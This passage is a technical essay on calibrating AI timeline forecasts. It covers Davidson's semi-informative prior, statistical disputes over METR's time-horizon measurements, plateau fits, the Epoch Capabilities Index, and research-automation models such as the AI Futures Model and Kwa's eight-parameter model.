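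In the other rows, the prior largely determines the answer. With *N* = 300, 64 years of failure lower the 16-year chance only from 5.1 to 4.2 percent. The record is also weak evidence for choosing between the rows, since 64 years of failure are only about 1.5 times as likely with *N* = 1,000 as with *N* = 100. Davidson similarly concludes that, in his framework, a probability below about 5 percent for AGI by 2036 mainly reflects a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years, rather than the failure to build it so far.

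He chose *N* by considering reference classes, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and technologies that transform work and society. He favours values from 100 to 1,000 and would find it hard to justify one below 50 or above 3,000. The probability of AGI by 2036 is 12 percent if *N* is 50 and 0.5 percent if *N* is 3,000.

Davidson's more general rule has a parameter, the number of virtual successes *v*, that controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. The chance for the next year becomes 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*), so a larger *v* makes each failure count for less. Davidson mostly sets *v* to 1, which gives about a 50 percent chance of success within the first *N* years.

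### What counts as a trial

A calendar year is an arbitrary unit, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total number of years that researchers have worked on AI, or in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems. He uses percentages because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of effort AGI requires. An increase from 100 to 200 units of effort therefore counts as much as one from 1,000 to 2,000.

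The table gives his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 for low, central and high first-trial probabilities. The last column combines the high probability with a start date of 2000, which leaves fewer failures to count.

| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High | High, later start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

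The last two definitions give higher chances because Davidson expected both inputs to grow quickly, which puts many trials in the years before 2036. In his projections, for example, the number of researchers grows by 11 percent a year, or more than fivefold in 16 years.

For his overall estimate, he starts with weights of 30 percent on each definition and 10 percent on AGI being impossible, then updates them on the absence of AGI so far. This gives an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give 1 to 18 percent by 2036. He set the weights by intuition, so the calculation mostly shows what those intuitions imply.

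### Does each failure make success less likely?

One objection is that the chance of building AGI changes from year to year. Nobody in 1956 had the hardware or the methods to build it, and later researchers built on earlier work, so years without AGI could be evidence of progress towards it.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI needs a fixed but unknown number of years of research, with every number from 1 to 200 equally likely. The chance of success in the first year is 1/200. After 64 years without AGI, the chance for the next year rises to 1/136, and the chance over the next 16 years is 12 percent. Davidson's rule with *N* = 200 also starts at 1/200, but after the same 64 years the yearly chance falls to 1/264, and the 16-year chance is 5.7 percent.

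Davidson replies that the lottery doesn't have to be literally true. His rule amounts to a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI requires, and he argues that other reasonable distributions would give similar results. He also tried versions in which researchers must achieve several goals in sequence. These made early success less likely but gave similar probabilities for 2036, because they assumed nothing about how many goals researchers had already achieved. The 200-year example shows that the shape of the distribution can still double the answer, although the plausible range for *N* changes it more.

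A forecaster who knows how far research has progressed shouldn't rely on this rule alone, because it counts every year without AGI as a failure, however much AI improved. If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2026, the number of failures will reach 70, with ten years left until the end of 2036. With *N* = 300, the rule's estimate of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 will have fallen from 4.2 to 2.6 percent, despite six years of rapid progress.

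Davidson presented the result as a prior for forecasters to update with other evidence. His Full Takeoff Model, which adds estimates of computing power, originally gave 2040 as the date of AGI, whereas the semi-informative prior gave a 20 percent chance of it by 2100. Coefficient Giving now notes on both Davidson's report and Roodman's article that some of the content may be outdated.

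## Fitting trends in measured AI capability

METR's record of time horizons is much shorter than Roodman's economic series, but it measures AI systems directly, and each point is based on a thousand or more test results. Calibrating a forecasting model on this record requires first estimating each AI system's horizon from its test results and then fitting a trend to the horizons, so assumptions about the tests also affect the trend.

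### From test results to a trend line

The current set of tasks has 66 very short software tasks, 157 longer ones from the HCAST collection, and five research-engineering problems from RE-Bench. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29 percent of the 228 tasks have no usable human times, only an expert's estimate. METR has measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

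Each AI system attempts each task about six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve for each system:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, and β is the slope, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for a success rate of 80 percent gives the 80 percent horizon:

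80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

A horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 are close to METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6. With these values, the curve predicts success on 98 percent of attempts at one-minute tasks, 82 percent at one-hour tasks and 37 percent at 30-hour tasks. The 80 percent horizon is about 1.2 hours.

METR chooses *h* and β to maximise the likelihood of the passes and fails. The tasks come in 79 families of similar tasks, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

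METR estimates the uncertainty in a model's time horizon with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time. A typical resample leaves out about 37 percent of the families. The spread of the refitted horizons shows how much the result depends on which tasks are in the suite. GPT-5's estimated horizon is 214 minutes, with a 95 percent interval of 117 to 480 minutes.

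The trend comes from a separate regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date. It weights every AI system equally, although some horizons are far less certain than others. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings, while the interval for OpenAI's o3 spans only 1.4. If systems deviated from the line only because of measurement error, Opus 4.6 should get about a sixth of o3's weight. If systems also differ from the trend by a true standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, it should get about a third. With equal weights, the noisiest observation has a large effect on the slope because it lies at the end of the record.

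### Treating tasks like exam questions

Item-response theory is a set of methods that educational testers developed to score exams. A student's percentage of correct answers depends on which questions were on the exam, so the tester estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. The standard two-parameter version is:

log-odds of success = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

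The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each question has its own difficulty and its own discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones.

METR's curve is similar, with AI systems as students and tasks as questions, but its slope depends on the AI system instead of the task. It also assumes that all tasks that take humans the same time are equally difficult.

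A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, published in February 2026, dropped that assumption and estimated the tests and the trend together:

difficulty = constant + *k* × ln(human time) + task's own deviation

ability = trend at the release date + AI system's own deviation

Because the joint model fits everything in one likelihood, an AI system with few informative results has less influence on the trend. Each system has its own deviation from the trend, since some systems are better than others released on the same day. The model treats these deviations as independent, so if real progress behaves more like a random walk, the model will still be overconfident about the growth rate.

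The reanalysis found that tasks that take humans the same amount of time vary widely in difficulty for AI systems. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 23.

### Four trends with different futures

The reanalysis fitted four shapes to the trend in ability, which here is the trend in the logarithm of the horizon: a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law and a curve that levels off. On data up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the four fitted almost equally well. Their Brier scores were all 0.067, and their leave-one-out log scores, summed over the test results, differed by at most about 6 points. But the curve that levels off almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the other three eventually pass any threshold.

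A member of METR's staff suggested that data going back to 2019 would help distinguish between the curve shapes. When the reanalysis included those data, the differences between the curves' log scores shrank to about 3 points, though none of the four smooth curves fit a visible bend in the record well.

Leave-one-out validation scores are a weak test of the trend. This validation usually removes one test result at a time, so the AI system's other results still determine its estimated ability. The system's own deviation term accounts for any gap between that ability and the trend, so the predicted result hardly depends on the trend's shape. Leave-future-out validation would be a more relevant test because it would remove all results from the newest AI systems.

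The record contains so little information about the trend's shape that the priors matter a great deal. In the reanalysis, AI coding tools chose the priors, and its author considered them reasonable. Those priors may be good enough for the task difficulties, which are estimated from thousands of test results, but a forecaster should run a prior predictive check on the trend's curvature before using the results.

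### The dispute over 80 percent horizons

When task difficulty varies this much, an 80 percent horizon can mean two things. The typical horizon is the task length at which an AI system has an 80 percent chance of completing a task of average difficulty. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has the same chance of completing a randomly chosen task.

Suppose an AI system succeeds 80 percent of the time on one-hour tasks of average difficulty. Suppose also that a third of one-hour tasks are average, a third are 4.7 times harder and a third are 4.7 times easier, and that the odds of success are inversely proportional to difficulty. The system then succeeds on 46 percent of the hard tasks and 95 percent of the easy ones, and its overall success rate is 74 percent. The easy tasks don't make up for the hard ones because a success rate of 80 percent can rise by at most 20 points. For the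 overall rate to be 80 percent, the tasks must be about 38 minutes long.

The gap between the typical and marginal horizons was much larger in the reanalysis. METR had reported an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reanalysis estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes, and argued that the marginal horizon is what matters in practice.

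METR staff agreed about which version matters but disputed the number. They pointed out that METR's curve already fits all tasks of a given length, hard and easy, so its 80 percent horizon is close to the marginal version. The reanalysis's author withdrew the claim that METR measures the typical version. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model, and its marginal 80 percent horizons were about twice METR's published figures for recent systems.

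One likely reason for the disagreement is that errors in the human times look like differences in difficulty. If an expert guesses two hours for a task that takes eight, the task will seem unusually hard for AI systems. The statistician's model treated guessed times separately, while the reanalysis did not.

These errors probably explain only part of the spread. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry estimates that 80 percent of human completion times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert guesses are within a factor of four. With two or three successful attempts per measured task, errors of that size would account for roughly a fifth of the variance in difficulty. Removing them would reduce the spread from 4.7-fold to about fourfold.

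The choice between the typical and marginal versions affects a forecast less than the difference in their levels suggests, because both grow at the same rate. In an example from the reanalysis that mixes the quadratic and power-law trends equally, the mean date for the 80 percent horizon to reach 125 years is June 2030 with the typical version and April 2031 with the marginal one. Switching to a straight line moves the date about 1.7 years later.

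### How much METR's choices matter

Barry's note tests how METR's results change under other reasonable analyses. A surprising weakness of the logistic curve is that failures on very short tasks can raise the estimated 50 percent horizon. AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and a steep curve gives such failures almost no probability, so including them makes the fitted curve shallower. The shallower curve then falls slowly for long tasks, where there are few data points to constrain it.

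To demonstrate this, Barry changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, a penalty on steep slopes that had the same effect as a bell-curve prior centred on a slope of zero. The penalty tended to lower the horizons of weak AI systems and raise those of strong ones, making growth look too fast.

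The table shows how other changes affect the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which was the highest at the time and the most sensitive to them.

| Analysis | 50% horizon, in hours |
|---|---|
| Published method | 12.0 |
| Human times capped at 8 hours | 10–11 |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7.6 |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 |
| Private tasks and correction for errors | 5.3 |

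Most of the drop in Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon when the public tasks are left out comes from RE-Bench, where it did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop just reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. For most other systems, leaving out the public tasks changed the horizon by 5 to 10 percent.

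Errors in human times inflate long horizons because the tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be ones whose recorded times are too high. To correct for this, Barry used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". He added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. If doubling the error variance multiplies the horizon by 1.56, removing the original error should divide it by 1.56, which gives the reduction from 12.0 to 7.6 hours. The correction is very uncertain because, in his simulations, adding that much error sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150 percent.

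Barry also compared curves by how well they predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI system predicted best, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each system adds more noise than information.

Measurement error affects estimated growth rates less than it affects the horizons themselves. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and Opus 4.6's was 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling time of 4.6 months. If Opus 4.6's horizon was really 5.3 hours, less than half that estimate, and GPT-4's figure is about right, the doubling time is 5.4 months, less than a month longer.

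In ErnestScribbler's robustness check, accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent, probably because the times from successful attempts understate the difficulty of tasks that some professionals fail. The remaining worry about growth rates is that METR may have assigned stronger professionals to harder tasks. The human times for long tasks would then be too short relative to those for short tasks, which would change the doubling time as well. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the published data.

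### Human time and difficulty for AI

Barry's alternatives mostly keep the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve that can only rise, shared by all 26 AI systems in their data. This curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere.

The first of the two fitted versions changes only the curve, and the second is a full item-response model in which tasks and families have their own deviations. Both predicted the results on unseen families better than METR's straight line with a shared slope, on all 12 combinations of score and weighting tested. The improvement came mostly from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95 percent intervals.

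The fuller version also allows for correlation between an AI system's repeated attempts at the same task. If METR's curve were right and attempts were independent, a system's attempts at a task would all pass or all fail about 60 percent of the time, but this actually happens 83 percent of the time. A system usually either can do a task or can't, so further attempts at the same task add little information. If the correlation between attempts is 0.5, for example, eight attempts carry as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Adding new tasks would narrow the intervals far more.

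Nguyen and Fithian then compared their estimates of ability, which have no natural unit, with METR's horizons. After rescaling, the two were almost identical (R² of 0.996), and METR's horizons matched these estimates more closely than they matched Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizons. METR's chart may therefore track general ability on its tasks better than it tracks task length. This supports using the chart to measure growth, but converting forecast ability back into hours is only reliable within the range of task lengths tested. Difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours. If 300-hour tasks are hardly more difficult than 30-hour ones, the horizon could jump tenfold with little improvement in ability.

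### Has growth already started to level off?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit a plateau as well as exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and then levels off, to 15 leading AI systems released up to November 2025:

horizon = γ / (1 + exp(−(δ₁ × date + δ₂)))

γ is the highest level the curve can reach. The inflection point, where growth in minutes per year is fastest, came out as 6 June 2025.

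A sigmoid reaches half its final level at its inflection point, which for the fitted curve is in early June 2025. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3 in April and 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August, so the horizon was about 112 minutes in early June. The fitted curve should therefore level off just below four hours. It was wrong about the near future, because Claude Opus 4.6 passed that level within months, and even the lower end of its interval is 5.3 hours.

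The choice of error measure made an early plateau more likely. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, while METR's regression uses logarithms. Predicting twice GPT-4's old estimate of 5.4 minutes adds only 29 to the sum of squared errors, but missing GPT-5's estimate by 10 percent adds 190. The years of growth before 2024 therefore have almost no effect on the fit. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 error would count about 50 times as much as the GPT-5 error. Logarithms suit these data better because METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon.

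This also explains much of the sigmoid's apparent advantage. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR did not choose its curve to minimise errors in minutes. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and say they want to show a plausible alternative, not to prove that progress is stalling.

The second model multiplies two sigmoids, one for basic capabilities with an inflection point in November 2024 and one for reasoning with an inflection point in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. By then that trend implied a time horizon of roughly six hours, well below what METR had measured, so the forecast was too low even before it flattened.

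The argument behind the second model is stronger than its fit to the data. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points can look roughly exponential for a long time before it levels off after the last one. In their formula, the growth rate falls as each technology matures, so growth stays exponential only if new breakthroughs replace old ones. The past record can't show whether new breakthroughs will continue.

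Later data showing longer horizons can rule out a plateau below those horizons but not a higher one, because a sigmoid far below its ceiling is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. A forecaster who takes saturation seriously should therefore put a prior on the ceiling, perhaps based on limits to investment or training data, rather than rely on a fitted inflection point.

### When AI systems outgrow the tests

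To measure a horizon well, METR needs tasks the AI system can do and tasks it can't. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to estimate an upper limit on its ability. METR then gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The suite had only five tasks of 16 hours or longer.

The ceiling makes forecasts hard to score. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gave a 60 percent range of about 15 to 40 hours for the longest horizon at the end of 2026. That range spans 1.4 doublings, while the measurement interval for Opus 4.6 alone spans 3.6.

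Statisticians call an observation censored if they know only that the value lies beyond some limit. The likelihood of a censored observation is the total probability of all the values it could have had:

p(at least *c* | θ) = 1 − Φ((ln *c* − *m*(θ)) / *s*)

Here *c* is the limit, *m*(θ) is the logarithm of the horizon that the forecasting model predicts, *s* is the standard deviation of the scatter around it, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The table compares this with treating 16 hours as an exact measurement, with *s* set to one doubling. The middle column shows likelihoods relative to the highest value.

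| Predicted horizon | Treated as exactly 16 hours | Treated as at least 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 8 hours | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 16 hours | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 32 hours | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 128 hours | 0.01 | 0.999 |

A forecaster who treats the limit as an exact measurement finds predictions of 8 and 32 hours equally good and practically rules out 128. With the censored likelihood, 32 hours is about five times as probable as 8, while 32 and 128 are hard to tell apart. The observation is therefore good evidence against slow growth, but it provides almost no information about how fast the growth is.

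Leaving out AI systems above the limit would bias the estimated growth rate downwards, because unusually capable systems reach the limit first. Missing measurements could have a similar effect, because the most capable systems are the hardest to measure. In August 2026, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent systems without a time horizon.

A forecaster who has the individual test results doesn't need a separate rule for censoring. Suppose an AI system passes five different 20-hour tasks, the slope is 0.6, and the results are independent. The probability of five passes is 3 percent if the system's horizon is 20 hours, 16 percent if it is 80 hours, and 42 percent if it is 320 hours. The likelihood keeps rising with the horizon, so any upper limit has to come from the prior or from failures on other tasks.

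### A second record from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the ceiling of a single suite by combining many benchmarks. It also uses item-response theory, but with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and each AI system has one capability score. When a benchmark becomes too easy, harder ones can extend the record, as long as enough AI systems have been tested on both the old and the harder benchmarks to link them.

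Nguyen and Fithian note that the index has no external unit like human time, which lets it use many more benchmarks but makes the scores harder to interpret on their own. Forecasters therefore often convert the index into time horizons by regressing the logarithm of METR's horizons on capability scores. Naam quotes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon.

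The conversion becomes unreliable above the range in which METR has good measurements. If an AI system scores 15 points above the last one with a reliable horizon, its estimated horizon is 8 times as long at five points per doubling, 13 times as long at four, and 5.7 times as long at six. These estimates also assume that the relationship stays straight, which the flat stretch in METR's tasks gives reason to doubt.

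The Indian Express reported a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's own version of the index. If horizons had been doubling every four months before the acceleration, and the old conversion from the index to horizons still held, they would now double about every two months. Naam doubts that such conversions describe real work. He calculates that, at 80 percent reliability, horizons derived from the index are 33 times as long as the tasks AI systems manage inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those they manage inside Google.

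The index is still useful as a second observation of the same underlying ability. A joint calibration can include a separate measurement equation for the index, with the conversion rate as an uncertain parameter. The forecaster also has to allow for shared errors, because both records rely heavily on tasks that computers can score. If the errors had a correlation of 0.7, averaging the two records would only reduce the standard deviation from 0.5 doublings to 0.46.

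METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, addresses part of this problem by adding tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that in one task, AI systems had to design new tests of AI capability, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, the systems were worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments.

If judgement improves more slowly than coding, one ability score per AI system is not enough. A forecaster can give each system two abilities with separate but correlated trends and let tasks depend on either or both. A system with an 80 percent chance of succeeding at a project's coding and a 30 percent chance of succeeding at its judgement calls would complete the project only 24 percent of the time if the two were independent. Better coding alone could not raise that above 30 percent.

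## Calibrating models of AI research automation

The trends in the last section link AI capability to dates or computing power. Models of research automation add a feedback loop, in which better AI systems do more of the research and so speed up the development of their successors. Modelling the loop requires at least two more relationships: how much of the research AI systems can do at each level of capability, and how much that speeds up progress. AI systems have done a substantial share of research for only a year or two, so the record contains few observations of either relationship. Forecasters have instead estimated them using judgement and anchoring.

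### Two earlier models

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the core shared by Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and Epoch AI's GATE (2025). Both start from an estimate of the effective compute needed to train AGI, based on comparisons with the human brain. They divide AI research into many tasks and assume how much more effective compute it takes to automate all of them than to automate 20 percent. At each step, the automated share and the available computing power determine the total research input. An equation like Jones's converts this input into better software, which raises effective compute and therefore the automated share. GATE also models how AI progress and the wider economy affect each other.

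The growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency come from data, but the effective compute required for AGI is a judgement. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, raising the requirement tenfold delays AGI by about a year. GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034, a few years later than the Full Takeoff Model does with updated growth rates.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model, the successor to its *AI 2027* timelines model, in December 2025. It uses trends in measured capability instead of the comparison with the brain. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, also matches the best humans in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In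 METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model.

The developers say that data support only some of the parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The table shows where some important values come from.

| Quantity | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Recent growth of time horizons | METR's measurements |
| Compute and staff of the leading company | Estimated histories, then projections |
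| Speed at which research taste improves | How fast AI systems passed through the human range on other measures |
| Present speed-up of programmers | Surveys, a trial and judgement |
| Time horizon an Automated Coder needs | Judgement |
| Whether horizon doublings get easier | Mostly theoretical argument |

To make a forecast, the program draws a value for each uncertain parameter, solves the equations with the compute and staffing projections, and records when each milestone arrives. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of dates. This is a Monte Carlo simulation from the prior, with anchoring in place of a likelihood. The program doesn't give less weight to a run that would have fitted the past badly.

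The developers specified correlations between the parameters for improvement in coding and those for improvement in research taste. Some parameters also affect progress both before and after full coding automation. As a result, runs that automate coding early tend to progress faster afterwards. In 17 percent of all runs, better research taste alone would make each doubling of the research speed-up take less than 0.7 times as long as the one before. Among runs that fully automate coding in 2027, the share is 35 percent.

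No historical record supports that link, because nobody has observed the period after full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the developers, doubts it because if automation comes late, companies will have accumulated far more compute by then, so progress afterward could be extremely fast.

The simulations also leave out most of the uncertainty about the equations. With Eli Lifland's settings, the new model's median path reached full coding automation five years later than the old one's. Changes to the equations, such as adding experiment compute and diminishing returns to research, accounted for about three of those years. Revised parameter estimates accounted for about one, and slower projected growth in compute and staff for another. Lifland allowed for further mistakes by moving his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

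### Anchoring the coding module

The part of the model that describes coding adds up the work of humans and AI agents at each level of capability. It has three degrees of freedom, meaning three numbers that the equations leave open:

- the present coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it
- the shape of the distribution of task difficulty, which determines whether automation comes gradually or nearly all at once
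- the capability level at which an Automated Coder becomes possible

Estimates of today's uplift set the starting point, and another parameter sets the shape. The time-horizon trend originally set the capability level. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added the growth of coding uplift and the growth of AI companies' revenue as alternatives to that trend.

A simplified version shows how these anchors are connected. Suppose uplift minus 1 (the excess) grows exponentially with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AI Futures Project sets the index at 161 in August 2026, growing by 15 points a year. If uplift is 2 now and 20 for an Automated Coder, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. If a time-horizon trend puts the Automated Coder at 191 points, it arrives in 24 months, so the excess must double every 5.6 months. If the forecaster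 instead measures a doubling time of 5 months, the Automated Coder arrives at about 188 points. Each anchor therefore implies a value for the quantity the other uses, and the forecaster can compare the two.

The time-horizon anchor is the most fragile because it requires specifying both a threshold and the shape of the trend. One parameter determines whether each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the last. According to Kwa, varying this parameter can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

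Going from a horizon of 1.2 hours at 80 percent reliability to a threshold of three working years, or 6,000 hours, takes 12.3 doublings. If every doubling takes 5.5 months, that is 68 months, but if the first takes 5.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, it is 40. The gap is wider in the full model because growth in compute and staff slows later on, which delays the slower path further.

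The first revision, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), combined new data with judgement. Kokotajlo shortened the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, mainly because of new measurements. He also lowered the threshold from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If doubling times stayed constant, the faster growth would bring the date forward by 18 months and the lower threshold by another 6. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

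Anchoring also hid an error in how the program linked time horizons to effective compute. The program assumed that effective compute was growing only as fast as it would have without AI's help. Suppose effective compute would double 3 times a year without AI and 3.6 times with it, and the horizon doubles 3 times a year. The program would calculate that each doubling of effective compute doubles the horizon. Applied to the actual growth in effective compute, this gives 3.6 horizon doublings a year, 20 percent more than the rate the program was meant to reproduce. The August version corrects this error.

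### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa wanted a model that was easier to understand and didn't depend on time horizons. He wrote it in about 15 hours and published it in February 2026. It has two equations:

d*S*/d*t* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1−β)

*f* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*v* × (ln(*C* × *S*) − ln *E*)))

*S* is software efficiency, *L* is human research labour and *C* is compute, so *C* × *S* is effective compute. *f* is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do. Humans work only on the rest, so when AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice the labour. The exponents α and ζ measure the returns to labour and compute, and β has the same role as in Jones's equation. *E* is the effective compute at which AI does half the tasks. *v* is the speed of automation. For *f* to rise from 50 to 73 percent, effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(1/*v*).

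| Quantity | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of *S* in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| *f* in January 2026 | 0.25–0.5 |
| 1/*v* | 1.5–4.2 |
| Labour's share of the returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12–0.35 |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8–1 |
| β | 0.3–1 |
| *L* | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| *C* | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |

Kwa calls these educated guesses, based on other models and on asking around. He draws the uncertain quantities independently from triangular distributions, but α and ζ are still dependent because he calculates both from labour's share and the total. If the distributions peak in the middle of their ranges, the correlation between α and ζ is about −0.65.

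The median date for automating 99 percent of AI research is 2032, and a calculation by hand gives a similar date. If AI does 37.5 percent of tasks in January 2026, the term inside the exponential has to rise by 5.1 to reach 99 percent. With 1/*v* at 2.85, effective compute must grow about 2 million-fold. It now grows 13-fold a year (2.6 × 5), and at that rate the increase takes 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. The date becomes early 2029 if 1/*v* is 1.5 and spring 2034 if it is 4.2.

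In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, only 1/*v* and β change the predicted date much. Labour's share hardly matters, because automation and the growth of compute both add rapidly to research input. He made several assumptions that slow progress, such as that AI never automates every task and that doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. He therefore suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

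The independent priors make this conclusion look firmer than it is. Kwa says dates after 2036 would require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. With triangular distributions that peak in the middle, the chance that 1/*v* exceeds 3.6 is 10 percent, and the chance that β exceeds 0.9 is 4 percent. Both happen in 0.4 percent of runs if they are independent, but in up to 4 percent if they have a common cause, such as research tasks being harder than they look.

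Kwa would like to backtest the model on data from before 2026 but thinks this is probably infeasible. Automation, the main effect in the model, was minimal before 2025. A fit to earlier years would test the assumptions about compute and software but would barely constrain *v*.

Even comparing 2025 with 2026 wouldn't determine *v* without better measurements. Suppose AI could do 20 percent of research tasks at the start of 2025, and effective compute then grew 13-fold in a year. If the share at the start of 2026 was 50 percent, 1/*v* is 1.9. If it was 37.5 percent, 1/*v* is 2.9, and if it was 25 percent, 1/*v* is 8.9, more than twice Kwa's upper limit. So his range for the present share is consistent with almost any speed of automation.

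Some of the missing historical data can still be collected. Kwa suggests giving older AI systems the tasks people now give to newer ones, which would show how much of the same work each generation could have automated. He also suggests repeating uplift studies over time and listing what gets automated each year.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred coding uplift to time horizons as an anchor. In its simplest form, the method assumes that the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially:

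months until Automated Coder = *T* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

*T* is the doubling time of the excess in months, *u* is the present uplift, and *U* is the uplift of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's medians are *T* = 5, *u* = 2 and *U* = 20. The excess has to grow 19-fold, from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings. That takes about 21 months and gives a date of May 2028.

The threshold matters less than with time horizons. The full model puts *U* at 32 in the median case, which would add only three and a half months. For the older model, Lifland and his co-author chose thresholds of ten years and six weeks, which are more than six horizon doublings apart, or over two years at 4 months per doubling.

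But the present uplift and its growth rate are hard to measure, and both estimates rely on the same surveys. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4 with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. The excess over 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. If the true uplift at the end was only 2, the excess doubled twice, or once every 3.5 months.

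| Assumption | Present uplift | Doubling time of the excess | Months to an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both surveys are right | 4 | 2.0 months | 5 |
| Both overstate the excess threefold | 2 | 2.0 months | 8 |
| Only the later survey is too high | 2 | 3.5 months | 15 |
| Kokotajlo's medians | 2 | 5.0 months | 21 |

Someone who reads the surveys differently therefore has to change the present uplift and the doubling time together. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that both surveys are right and a 50% chance that only the later one is wrong, the date is either 5 or 15 months away. Drawing the two parameters independently instead puts half the probability on 8 or 9 months. Ignoring the dependence makes this forecast too narrow, because a high present uplift and a short doubling time both bring the date forward, whereas it made the forecast too wide in the example with effective compute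 at the start.

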